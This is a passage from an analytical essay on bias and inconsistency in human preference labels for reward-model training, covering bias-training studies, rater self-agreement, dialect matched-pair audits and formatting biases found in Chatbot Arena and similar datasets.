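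Forscher, Mitamura and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the prejudice habit*, repeated the experiment with 292 students. Everyone took a race IAT and learned their score. Those in the training group also watched a narrated slide show about implicit bias and its consequences, which then taught them five strategies:

- noticing a stereotypical response and replacing it
- imagining people who contradict the stereotype
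- looking for information about the individual
- taking the other person's perspective
- seeking more contact with members of the group

After learning each strategy, they thought of ways to use it in their own lives. At the end they wrote an essay on how the training might benefit high school students, since people often persuade themselves when they argue for something. Every other day for the next two weeks, both groups received a link to a survey and another IAT.

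D scores fell by about 0.011 a day in both groups, so the training had no detectable effect on them. The original result may have been a fluke in a small sample, or taking the IAT so often may have lowered everyone's scores and hidden the effect of the training. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups includes an extra improvement of up to 0.008 a day for the trained students, or about 0.11 over two weeks. That would be worthwhile by the standards of this field, so the replication makes a large effect unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one.

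The training did increase students' concern about discrimination relative to the control group, by about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale over the two weeks. They were also more likely to call something biased or wrong when they described their thoughts and conversations about race. Their awareness that they might fall short of their own standards rose at first but returned to its earlier level in the second week. Two years later, the researchers contacted some of the students again for a seemingly unrelated study. Those who had received the training were more likely to object on a public forum to an essay that endorsed racial stereotyping.

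Objecting to an essay is a real change in behavior, and it occurred even though the training had not lowered IAT scores relative to the control group. But people object deliberately, after noticing a problem, and a rater who picks the standard-English answer because it sounds a little more reliable hasn't noticed one.

More promisingly, Scott (2023) cites research in which habit-breaking workshops of two hours or more increased the hiring of women as university faculty. This may be a counterexample to the skeptic's claim about behavior, but the result might not carry over to raters. Members of a hiring committee spend weeks on one decision and can challenge each other's reasons, while a rater usually makes many quick decisions alone.

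### Training the police

Police departments have tried bias training on a much larger scale. In *The Impact of Implicit-Bias-Oriented Diversity Training on Police Officers' Beliefs*, Lai and Lisnek (2023) studied 3,764 American officers who took Managing Bias, a day-long course developed by the Anti-Defamation League, a civil rights organization. *Diversity Training*, the Association for Psychological Science's account of the study, describes an interactive workshop on how biases arise and affect police work, followed by training in strategies for managing them. Officers answered surveys just before the course, just after it and a month later.

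Immediately after the course, officers knew more about bias, were more concerned about it and intended to use the strategies. A month later they still knew more, but their concern had returned to its original level and they were using the strategies less than they had intended. The surveys relied on officers' own reports, which, if anything, probably exaggerate how often they used the strategies.

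An evaluation in New York examined whether implicit bias training changed officers' behavior. The police department gave more than 14,000 officers a one-day training, sending different groups of commands at different times over about a year, so researchers could compare trained officers with those not yet trained. WCLK (2020), a public radio station, reported that officers understood implicit bias better after the training but that the researchers found no meaningful change in ethnic disparities in arrests and other encounters. Robert Worden, the lead author, called this a null result, which neither proves nor disproves that the training changes behavior. *Disrupting the Effects of Implicit Bias*, a review of research on policing, concludes that recent evaluations have shown at best no effect on disparities in the field. It recommends giving officers fewer opportunities to use discretion.

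These results don't transfer directly to raters. Disparities in arrests also depend on where commanders send their officers, who calls the police and what the law requires, so training could improve an officer's judgment without changing the disparities much. A preference label depends far more on one person's judgment, so training that improved a rater's judgment should also change the labels.

The police research suggests that a general course teaches people about bias more easily than it changes how they work. Lai told APS that trainers may need to identify the daily tasks in which officers are likely to discriminate and develop strategies for each. A vendor could do this more easily than a police department because its raters do the same few tasks repeatedly. It could give them a rule such as "check the number in each answer before you compare the wording" instead of a lecture on implicit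 bias.

### If the effect only has to last a session

Raters produce labels in sessions, so an intervention that wears off overnight could still be useful if the vendor repeated it before each session. None of the nine interventions would then have to work for two days.

However, repetition may weaken the effect. Lai and colleagues used each intervention once per person, and a story about a kidnapping is likely to be less gripping after many readings. Their experiments also do not show that an effect lasts through several hours of work.

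A more serious problem is that lowering raters' IAT scores may barely change their labels. Suppose a vendor uses the story before every session and it always lowers IAT scores by 0.52 standard deviations. If scores correlate at .15 with how often raters choose standard English, and the relationship is entirely causal, the average rate of choosing standard English would fall by 0.52 × .15 × 5, or about 0.4 percentage points, to 52.6 percent. Even with a correlation of .37, the average for the most favorable group of studies in the meta-analysis by Kurdi and colleagues, the rate would be about 52 percent.

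These calculations concern interventions meant to change behavior by first changing the association. A vendor can instead give raters information about the judgment itself.

### Telling raters about dialect or their own opinions

In 2019, Sap and colleagues tested whether raters' bias can be reduced in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. They asked groups of online workers whether tweets were offensive to them and whether the tweets could offend anyone. One group saw only the tweets. Another also saw each tweet's probable dialect, with instructions to treat it as a clue to the author's race. Workers who saw that a tweet was probably in African American English were significantly less likely to say that it could offend someone.

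This prompt probably worked by giving workers information. A word that is insulting in one dialect may be friendly in another, so a worker who knows which dialect a tweet is in can interpret it better, even if her attitude toward the dialect's speakers hasn't changed. The same prompt might do less for a rater comparing two answers about the number of rings in a video. She already understands both, and the problem is that one sounds more trustworthy to her.

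In *Understanding and Mitigating Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments* (2019), Hube and colleagues had crowd workers judge whether statements on controversial topics were neutral or opinionated. Workers with strong views on a topic tended to label the statements in a biased way, and even experienced workers had trouble setting their views aside. Warning workers about the influence of their opinions reduced the bias.

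In both studies, the researchers changed labels without first changing anyone's score on a psychological test. The skeptic's fourth premise is therefore too broad. It describes brief attempts to change associations quite well, but it does not follow that nothing can change raters' judgments while they work.

Awareness training had less success in *Giving Robots a Voice* (van Rijn, Mertes and colleagues, 2024), a project that mainly aimed to match voices to pictures of 175 robots. British participants described the robots in their own words, and others rated them on 40 qualities such as "feminine", "cute" and "intelligent". Participants tended to see feminine robots as cute and friendly and masculine ones as assertive and intelligent.

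To see whether they could reduce such stereotypes, the researchers repeated both tasks with new participants, who first read a fact sheet about implicit bias and took an IAT before and after reading it. On average, these participants answered six of eight questions about the fact sheet correctly, but their IAT scores did not change significantly. The 78 people who described the robots used much the same words as the untrained group, and the frequencies of the shared words correlated at .78. The researchers also calculated how strongly each pair of qualities, such as "feminine" and "cute", went together in the ratings of the 202 people who rated the robots. The pattern correlated at .91 with that of the untrained group.

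Van Rijn and colleagues conclude that the training did not substantially change the responses, and suggest its effects may have been too short-lived. But participants did the labeling after the training, and their scores had not fallen even then. It seems more likely that reading a fact sheet was too weak an intervention.

The figure of .91 is also weaker evidence than it looks. It shows that the pattern of relationships between qualities stayed much the same, but not whether those relationships became weaker. If the training had halved every correlation, so that the one between "feminine" and "cute" fell from .60 to .30, the two patterns would still correlate perfectly. The 40 qualities form 780 pairs, and the few that involve gender stereotypes could change a good deal without much effect on the overall figure. The trained and untrained groups took part at different times instead of being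 randomly assigned, so other differences between them might have hidden an effect.

### Too much correction

An intervention can also make raters overcorrect. If raters choose standard English in 53 percent of equal pairs, and a warning about dialect reduces this to 45 percent, a 3-point bias toward standard English becomes a 5-point bias toward African American English. Raters might overcorrect because they cannot tell how much the dialect influences them and have to guess how far to adjust. They might also infer that the vendor wants them to choose the dialect more often and comply, as the students did when researchers asked them to fake the IAT.

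Workers in the study by Sap and colleagues labeled fewer tweets in African American English as offensive when a prompt told them the dialect. The drop is an improvement where workers had misunderstood the dialect. But some tweets in African American English are offensive, and if the prompt led workers to label those as inoffensive, it also introduced errors. The overall drop doesn't show how many errors the prompt removed and how many it added.

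*Interventions designed to reduce implicit prejudices and implicit stereotypes* (FitzGerald, Martin and colleagues, 2019), a review of 30 articles, cites evidence that telling people to avoid stereotyping can increase their bias. It also cites a study in which people who recalled times they had been unbiased then showed more implicit bias, while people who recalled their failures showed less. A certificate for completing bias training could likewise increase raters' bias if it convinced them that they no longer had a problem. FitzGerald and colleagues identified no intervention reliable enough for practical use, and they warn that ineffective training may give organizations false confidence.

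A vendor can test whether a prompt helps by randomly assigning it to half of its raters and mixing matched pairs into everyone's ordinary work. If the unprompted group chooses standard English 53 percent of the time, the vendor would need about 4,350 judgments in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 50 percent, and about 17,400 for a fall to 51.5 percent. It would need more in practice because judgments by the same rater tend to be alike. Some of the pairs should also contain a factual error in one answer, half of the time in the standard English version and half in the African American English version. If prompted raters split evenly on the pairs without errors but began to accept wrong answers in African American English, the prompt would have made their labels worse.

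## Whether raters repeat their own judgments

A developer can test whether each rater would give the same preference label again by showing raters some pairs of answers twice. The IAT did poorly on this kind of test, with an average correlation of only .50 between people's scores on two occasions. Comparing prompted and unprompted raters doesn't measure this consistency, because it shows only how a whole group's labels move.

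Developers check whether different raters agree more often than they check whether each rater repeats the same judgments. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4 percent of the time on average. We can't tell from that figure alone why they disagreed. The experts may have wanted different things from a report, or each may have been unsure which report was better.

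Suppose every rater leans toward the same answer in a pair and chooses it 80 percent of the time. Two raters then agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of cases, despite identical opinions. A rater who judged the pair twice would agree with herself equally often. But if each rater nearly always repeated her own choice, 68 percent agreement between raters would mean that their opinions differ. *Consistency is Key* (2023) therefore argues for measuring both agreement between raters and each rater's agreement with herself. Its systematic review of natural language processing research found that researchers rarely report the latter.

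### How often people change their answers

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small direct test. Participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair drew on stored personal information. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of these pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68 percent of the pairs. The rate was 73.9 percent when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6 percent when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers then trained and tested their reward model only on the strong preferences. With so few pairs, the 95 percent interval for the overall rate runs from about 57 to 79 percent, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance.

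*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) has far more data, but on choices about which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. It analyzes responses from 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognize. On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, more often when the choice involved harder trade-offs. Someone who departs from their usual answer 20 percent of the time will give different answers on two occasions about 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), so the top of the range is about as unstable as the judgments of chatbot answers.

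Carelessness does not fully explain these changes, because people who considered more factors were less consistent, and people who took longer to decide were slightly less consistent. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), an earlier study of choices about who should receive a kidney, found that only 5 of 52 participants gave the same answer every time a scenario was repeated, although most were more than 90 percent consistent on average.

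Some people may also have changed their minds for good reasons. Many participants in Keswani and colleagues' study relied more and more over the sessions on the factor that mattered most to them. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what they thought, and we can't tell which from their choices alone. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one rater rescored some images after six months. The two sets of scores agreed moderately, with a weighted kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. After examining the changed scores, the researchers concluded that the rater had become more sensitive to errors in the images. One rater is very little evidence, but a vendor that drops raters for inconsistency might lose some who are improving.

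Inconsistent labels can weaken a reward model without much effect on its accuracy. Wu trained reward models on preference labels after randomly swapping the winner and loser in some pairs. With 10 percent of pairs swapped, the smaller of two models lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy. But the average gap between its scores for winning and losing answers fell by half once about 16 percent were swapped (33 percent for the larger model). Swapping the 30 percent of pairs with the closest scores nearly eliminated the signal. This is a worst case, because undecided raters would reverse only about half of their close calls.

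### Four explanations for a changed score

Ghafouri and colleagues draw on survey research to explain why people contradict themselves. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that on many policy questions, people's answers at different times were almost unrelated. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion and to answer only because someone had asked. Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers non-attitudes, distinguish them from three other kinds of response, and look for all four in PRISM, a public collection of ratings.

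*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains 68,371 scored answers from 1,500 people. Participants talked with language models and rated each answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the system recorded as a number from 1 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a person had given the same answer from the same model two scores at least 15 points apart. They classified them as follows:

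| Category | Explanation | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no real opinion | A routine greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 (57%) |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms an opinion on the spot, based on whatever comes to mind | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 (32%) |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads the answer or the task | A reply that only repeated the user's question scored 47 and 1 | 4 (9%) |
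| Genuine preference | The rater has a real opinion that has not settled | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 1 (2%) |

The 57 percent is a share of these 44 cases, not of all labels. Ghafouri and colleagues selected the cases because the scores differed, and they do not report how many identical answers received similar scores. This selection also explains why genuine preferences are so rare in the table, since anyone with a settled opinion would have given similar scores and would not have been included.

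They also report that the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart to about 20 percent of similar items in PRISM. The figure covers 136 pairs, which they found with an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. Both the prompt and the answer were identical in only 65 of those pairs. In the others, people may have given different scores because the answers were different.

Ghafouri and colleagues' classification depends heavily on their own judgment. They asked, among other things, whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They decided that nobody could have one about a greeting, so they classified all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. They cite this pattern as evidence that the categories are meaningful, but it follows largely from how they coded the exchanges.

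The rating procedure may also explain some of the differences. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), which reuses the data, participants started each conversation by rating answers from up to four models side by side. A plain greeting might get a higher rating next to a garbled one than next to a warmer one. Participants then rated two answers at a time from the model they had liked best. Two replies to "thank you" can easily be identical, so some of the 44 cases might be identical answers that a person rated at the same time. Repeating a whole pair avoids the first problem, because the rater compares the answer with the same alternative both times.

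### Different wordings and inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined *PluriHarms* (2026), in which Americans rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers looked for prompts with similar meanings. They found seven pairs, and one researcher judged that three of them made the same request in different words. In 16.7 percent of 281 comparisons on these three pairs, a person's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version.

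Three pairs is a small sample, and the prompts in each pair may not be equivalent. In a pair about finding weaknesses in an app, one prompt included a statement that the researcher would not exploit them, while the other included a request for "detailed steps". A careful rater could reasonably find the second more harmful. Some people might also have changed their scores by 30 points if they had seen exactly the same prompt twice, so the full 16.7 percent cannot be attributed to wording.

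Average scores help separate noise from a shared effect. For the app pair, 22 percent of people changed their score by more than 30 points, yet the averages were almost the same (48.2 and 49.3) because changes in opposite directions canceled out. For the reactor pair, 24 percent changed their score by that much, and the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7. Adding raters would average out the changes in the app pair but not the drop in the reactor pair. If the two reactor prompts are equivalent, their wording has biased the scores.

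Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater on each theme, such as privacy or self-harm. They divided the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance expected from the same number of that rater's scores chosen at random. Raters with below-average ratios rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the others did, and the correlation between a rater's average ratio and average harm rating was −.65.

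They then simulated panels of five raters who decided by majority whether a prompt was harmful. In the main text, they report that leaving out the inconsistent raters flipped the verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. But in the appendix, they list 17 flipped prompts for panels of consistent raters and 11 for panels of inconsistent ones. The total of 28 would be about 18.6 percent of a set of 150 prompts, so the 18.6 percent figure may combine the two. If so, leaving out the inconsistent raters flipped only about 11 percent of verdicts.

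The more serious problem is that the ratio doesn't measure whether people repeat their judgments. A rater who scores a mild privacy question 20 and a dangerous one 90 may be drawing a sensible distinction, but the difference raises her ratio. Someone who scores every privacy question 95 looks perfectly consistent, and also rates the prompts as more harmful on average. Part of the correlation may therefore come from how the researchers defined the ratio, so the correlation is weak evidence that people who contradict themselves are more lenient.

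Race, sex, age, education, income, politics, religion and the psychological traits in the data did not usefully predict the ratio, though with 97 people, the analysis could have missed small effects. The ratio varied more between themes than between people, which suggests that a vendor would learn more by looking for themes with unstable scores than for unstable raters.

### When raters shift together

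A rater's changes of mind do little harm to a large dataset if they are independent of everyone else's. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that strain makes raters favor comforting answers, and they propose that working conditions could push many raters that way at once. Raters at the same vendor often share policies, schedules and workloads. Some may also review violent or abusive material for other projects, or see distressing prompts in the comparisons they rate.

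The overall shift is the share of labels from strained raters multiplied by the change in those raters' choices. For example, if strained raters provide 20% of the labels and their probability of choosing the comforting answer rises by 0.15, the overall probability rises by 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03, from 0.50 to 0.53.

Measuring self-agreement could miss a shift in how a rater judges when strained. Suppose she chooses the comforting answer 50 percent of the time when rested and 65 percent when strained. Her two judgments of the same pair would match half the time if she made both while rested, and also if she made one in each state (0.50 × 0.65 + 0.50 × 0.35). To detect the shift, a developer has to compare how often raters choose the comforting answer in each state. About 170 independent judgments per state would give an 80 percent chance of detecting this 15-point change.

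Nobody has yet shown directly that psychological strain changes raters' preference labels, and the evidence that annotation work causes strain comes mostly from content moderation. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that raters will prefer validating answers more as their exposure to distressing material grows, but only companies with records of individual raters can check this. Even a clear trend could have another cause, for example if the raters with the most exposure also received different tasks. Labels that stayed stable over time, after allowing for changes in topics, models and instructions, would count against the hypothesis.

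### Consistent but biased

Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 percent of items adds only about 5 percent to a project's cost, and they recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater. That many repeats can catch someone who answers at random on easy pairs, but they measure an individual's consistency poorly. If a rater makes the same choice on 14 of 20 repeated pairs, the 95 percent interval for her long-run rate runs from about 50 to 90 percent. With 70 of 100, the interval is still about 61 to 79 percent.

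Pooled labels can be much more stable than individual ones. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected judgments about where to place advertisements in chatbot answers. It repeatedly split the labels into random halves and estimated the raters' overall preferences from each. The reliability of these estimates was about .97, so very little of the result was noise. But a bias shared by the raters would appear in both halves, so it would not lower this figure.

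A rater's consistency doesn't rule out bias either. Ghafouri and colleagues describe consistency as necessary but not sufficient for a valid judgment. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" may do so every time, even if the developer meant something else. A rater who always marks down African American English will also pass repetition tests.

Selecting consistent raters could make the labels more biased. Suppose 1,000 raters compare equally good answers that differ only in dialect. Sixty always choose standard English, and the other 940 pick at random, so the pool chooses standard English 53 percent of the time. When the vendor repeats the pairs, the 60 biased raters repeat their choices every time and the others only half the time. If the vendor kept only the 60 most consistent raters, every label on such pairs would favor standard English. The effect would be much smaller in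 ordinary work, because many pairs differ clearly in quality and fair raters would repeat those choices too. The vendor could reduce it further by testing consistency only on pairs in which one answer is plainly better, but dialect is also least likely to change anyone's choice on those pairs.

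## Looking for bias in the labels instead of in the rater

To find a dialect bias that consistency tests miss, a developer has to change an answer's dialect, keep everything else the same, and see whether raters' choices change. If this works, correcting bias doesn't require measuring it in each rater, and the skeptic's first premise is false.

Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Social Biases of Crowd Workers using Counterfactual Queries*, proposed an early version for people who label data online. In their example, workers use a five-point scale to rate how likely a convict is to reoffend within two years. A worker sees the record of Melvin Stewart, a 44-year-old Black man with a burglary charge and three prior convictions. Much later she sees William Mulligan, a 43-year-old White man with the same criminal record. If her two ratings differ, race may have influenced her. Her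 bias score is the average size of the difference over many such pairs. A developer could drop workers with high scores or give their labels less weight.

This method needs no correct answers, which is useful for subjective tasks. By contrast, *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2023) compared 109 raters' labels for misogynistic tweets with experts' labels. Raters' politics, personality and sexist attitudes were all related to how often they agreed with the experts. A study like this can show which raters disagree with the experts, but it cannot reveal a bias that the experts share.

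Ghai and colleagues collected no data, and their score ignores the direction of each difference, so random errors add up instead of canceling. A worker with no racial bias who wavers at random between 3 and 4 will give different ratings in half of the pairs, for a score of 0.5. A worker who rates the Black convict one point higher in half of the pairs, and gives equal ratings in the rest, also scores 0.5. Keeping the plus and minus signs would fix this, because the first worker's average would be about zero and the second's would still be 0.5.

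### A matched-pair audit

For preference labels, a developer could run the audit as follows:

1. Choose a feature that should not affect the choice, such as dialect when raters are supposed to judge accuracy.
2. Write several hundred answers in two versions that differ only in that feature. Have speakers of the dialect check that both versions sound natural and mean the same thing.
3. Mix the pairs into the raters' ordinary work, with the usual instructions, and decide at random which version goes on the left.
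4. Collect labels from many raters, with only a few pairs for each.
5. Calculate how far the share of choices for one version departs from 50 percent, and the margin of error.

The instructions matter because a different question can produce a different result. In *DialectLLM* (2026), native speakers of six varieties of English compared pairs of replies and judged which better represented how a model should respond in their dialect. They preferred the less colloquial reply in about 81 percent of cases and the more colloquial one in about 4 percent. Some explained that the reply they rejected was too colloquial for an AI. Black Americans surveyed in *My LLM might Mimic AAE -- But When Should it?* (2025) likewise strongly preferred mainstream English from AI in formal situations. These results show how people want a model to write, but not whether colloquial wording would sway the same people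 when they are trying to pick the more accurate answer.

Showing the two answers in random order keeps raters' habits about position from distorting the audit. Suppose that raters choose the right-hand answer 55 percent of the time and don't care about dialect. If the standard-English version is on the right in 60 percent of pairs, it will win 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 51 percent of them, and the developer will see a small dialect bias that doesn't exist.

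### Adding the bias to the formula

The Bradley-Terry model, which developers use to turn choices into scores, needs only one more term to include a bias:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B) + b(z(A) − z(B)))

Here r is the quality of an answer as the rater sees it, apart from the dialect. The marker z is 1 if the answer is in standard English and 0 if it is in African American English, and b is the effect of the dialect. If both answers are in the same dialect, z(A) − z(B) is zero, so the pair provides no information about b.

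In a matched pair the two answers are equally good, so r(A) − r(B) is zero. If A is the standard-English version, the formula reduces to sigmoid(b), so if A wins 53 percent of the time, b is about 0.12.

The same b has less effect on the choices when one answer is clearly better:

| Quality advantage of A | A's win rate without bias | A's win rate if only A is in standard English | Shift (points) |
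|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 53.0% | 3.0 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 75.4% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 95.8% | 0.5 |

A developer who looked for dialect bias only in easy comparisons might well miss it. The table uses the same b for every pair, but if raters rely on dialect only when they can't tell which answer is better, the shift in easy comparisons would be even smaller than the table shows.

A developer can also fit this formula to ordinary comparisons between answers of different quality. But she needs outside information about quality, such as a fact-check of each answer, because she cannot separate b from r using the labels alone.

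### Measuring a pool but not a person

The number of comparisons the audit needs depends on the size of the bias. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift from 50 to 53 percent, with the usual 5 percent two-sided test, it is

n = (1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.84 × √(0.53 × 0.47))² / 0.03² ≈ 2,200

With 2,200 comparisons and a result of 53 percent, the 95 percent interval runs from about 51 to 55 percent, and b is between 0.04 and 0.20. The developer would know that the labels lean toward standard English, but not precisely by how much.

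If 1,000 raters split the 2,200 comparisons, each has to judge only two or three test pairs. Measuring one rater is much harder. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so a rater who chose standard English 53 times might have a long-run rate anywhere from 43 to 63 percent. To detect a 3-point lean, the developer would need all 2,200 comparisons from her, which would take almost a full working week at one minute each.

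It is also better to spread the comparisons across many raters. If raters' long-run rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, two choices by the same rater have a correlation of about 0.01. If 100 raters judge 22 pairs each, their 2,200 comparisons give about as much information as 1,800 independent ones. If ten raters judge 220 pairs each, that figure falls to about 690, because the result depends heavily on which ten people the developer hired.

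The same is true of the texts. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) describes an experiment in which 19 language models did the labeling instead of people. The researchers wrote 15 self-introductions and 20 messages in both standard and African American English and collected 144,402 responses. For the main test, they averaged the responses to each text and compared the two versions across the 15 pairs of self-introductions or the 20 pairs of messages. With thousands more responses to the same self-introduction, the result for that text would be more precise, but we would learn little more about dialect in general.

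Letting raters declare a tie can reduce the number of comparisons the audit needs. Suppose that 80 percent of the labels are ties, 13 percent favor standard English and 7 percent favor the dialect. If each tie counts as half a win for each version, standard English again gets 53 percent. A tie adds less noise than a coin flip, so about 430 comparisons would now be enough. But a rater with a slight lean may press "tie" in the audit and still follow the lean when she has to choose. The audit should therefore offer ties only if the raters' ordinary task does.

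### Rewrites that change more than one thing

The second step, writing two versions that differ in only one feature, is probably the hardest. Developers often have a language model do the rewriting, and it tends to make other changes too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this by changing whether movie reviews started with a vowel, which should not affect their scores. They added typos to reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite them so that they started with a consonant. In one review, GPT-4o changed a misspelled version of "It was great to see" to "Great to see", but it also corrected the spelling. A reward model scored the original −7.6 and the rewrite −5.6. Anyone who compared only these two scores would conclude that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

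Reber and colleagues solve this by rewriting the text twice. They asked GPT-4o to change the first rewrite back so that it started with a vowel again. The second rewrite began "It was great to see", had no typos and also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that the vowel makes no difference. As they added more typos, the effect estimated from the double rewrite stayed near zero, while the estimates from simpler comparisons moved further from it.

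When Reber and colleagues applied the correction to well-known reward models, the effect of length was much smaller than a plain comparison of longer and shorter answers suggested. They think much of the "length bias" attributed to reward models may come from how people measured it.

An auditor can also use double rewrites with human raters. Reber and colleagues prove that the method works if the unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and if their effect on the score adds to that of the target feature without interacting with it. The first condition is doubtful for dialect. If a language model writes smooth standard English but clumsy African American English, the clumsiness will appear in only one version, however many times the model rewrites the text.

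The dialect audit of reward models by Mire and colleagues may suffer from this problem, because its machine translations followed fixed rules. Students who spoke the dialect had rated social media posts translated this way at 4.69 out of 5 for preserving the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. One of the audit's translated answers invites the user to "uploat" blood test results. The reward models' preference for mainstream English ranged from 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations on the machine-translated texts. On the 2,365 pairs that people had written, the results ranged from 0.34 in favor of mainstream English to 0.65 in favor of the dialect.

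The direction of translation may explain the difference. Most of the human-written pairs started as tweets in African American English, which people translated into mainstream English. If reward models give lower scores to translations in general, this would hurt the dialect in the machine-translated set and help it among the tweets. The two sets also differed in other ways. For instance, the tweets were not answers to any question.

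An auditor could separate the two effects by taking half of the original texts from each dialect and translating them into the other. Let b be the advantage, in log-odds, that Standard English gets from dialect alone, and let t be the advantage that an original text has over a translation. Standard English then has an advantage of b + t when it is the original and b − t when it is the translation, and the average of the two is b. If it wins 56 percent of comparisons as the original and 50 percent as the translation, the log-odds are 0.24 and 0, so b and t are both 0.12. This works only if translations into each dialect are about equally clumsy, which speakers of both could check.

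### When raters notice the test

Two answers that differ in only one feature draw attention to it. A rater who sees the same sentence in two dialects may guess what the developer is testing and choose more carefully than usual.

The human audit in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* covered five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers used double rewrites to make 100 pairs in which one version had more of the feature, and three people judged every pair. Each person could judge at most three pairs per feature, so the study measured the pool of judges rather than individual judges.

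On average, people slightly disliked the versions with more of the feature (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while reward models scored them higher (+0.36). So reward models may have a strong bias toward a style that human raters don't favor when they see it in isolation.

But raters may judge the same features differently in ordinary work. In 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4 percent of the time. People were less favorable to jargon in the matched pairs. Perhaps it stood out so much in those pairs that they corrected for it, in which case the audit understates the bias in ordinary labels. Or the answers with jargon in the training data may also have been more expert, in which case those labels are less biased than they seem. The participants also had to justify each choice in writing,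 which may have made them more careful than working raters.

Drawing attention to a feature doesn't always make people resist it. List formatting was more strongly related to people's choices in the matched pairs than in the training data. But with only 100 pairs per feature, the margin of error is about 10 points, so small differences between the two settings could be due to chance.

Ghai and colleagues suggest disguising the test by placing the two versions far apart, rephrasing the text and changing details that should not matter. In their example, they changed the convict's age by a year and gave him a different name. Each disguise makes the two versions a less exact match. A name can also suggest class or religion, so "Melvin Stewart" and "William Mulligan" may differ in more than race.

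A developer who collects preference labels can avoid showing raters the two versions together. One group compares the standard-English version with an unrelated third answer, and another group compares the African American English version with that same answer. If raters choose the standard-English version more often, the dialect affected their choices. But this design compares two noisy percentages, as the test of a prompt does, so it also takes about 4,350 comparisons in each group to detect a 3-point difference, or four times the side-by-side audit's total.

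The extra cost may be unnecessary when the developer is measuring a pool of raters, because someone who sees only two or three test pairs in weeks of work is unlikely to notice a pattern. The test is harder to hide from a rater who has to judge hundreds of these pairs.

### Using labels that already exist

Developers already have large collections of preference labels, and searching them for bias takes much less work than writing matched pairs. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) examined 49,865 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote for the better of two models' answers. Bold text appeared in 7.6 percent of winning answers and 4.5 percent of losing ones, and lists appeared in 38.8 percent of winners and 31.7 percent of losers.

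These gaps understate the preference for bold text and lists, because pairs in which both answers or neither use a feature cannot show a preference for it. When only one answer used bold text, that answer must have won at least 63 percent of the time (7.6 / (7.6 + 4.5)). The same calculation gives at least 55 percent for lists.

Still, neither figure measures the effect of formatting on users. Models that use a lot of bold text may also write better answers. The winning answers were also longer, averaging 192 words against 160, and longer answers have more room for lists. To isolate formatting, Zhang and colleagues removed a particular format from answers that contained it, producing 200 matched pairs per format. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5 percent of the time. But they tested these pairs only on automated judges, so their evidence about people is still correlational.

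### Finding features nobody thought to test

An auditor who writes matched pairs has to decide in advance what to look for. Researchers have tried to avoid this limitation by using software to search preference labels for features that predict raters' choices.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to guess the rules behind the labels. The model receives a pair of answers and the rater's choice, and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining principle to the dataset, and the researchers keep the ones that best reproduce the raters' choices.

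To look for biases, Findeis and colleagues generated 400 principles from 1,000 comparisons, picked out the suspicious ones by hand and tested them on about 13,000 comparisons from three datasets. The percentages below are how often raters chose the answer that fitted the principle, among the comparisons where it applied:

| Select the response that... | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
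| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 52% | 57% | 58% |
| provides a numbered list format | 73% | 62% | 72% |
| emphasizes neutrality over providing information | 50% | 41% | 58% |

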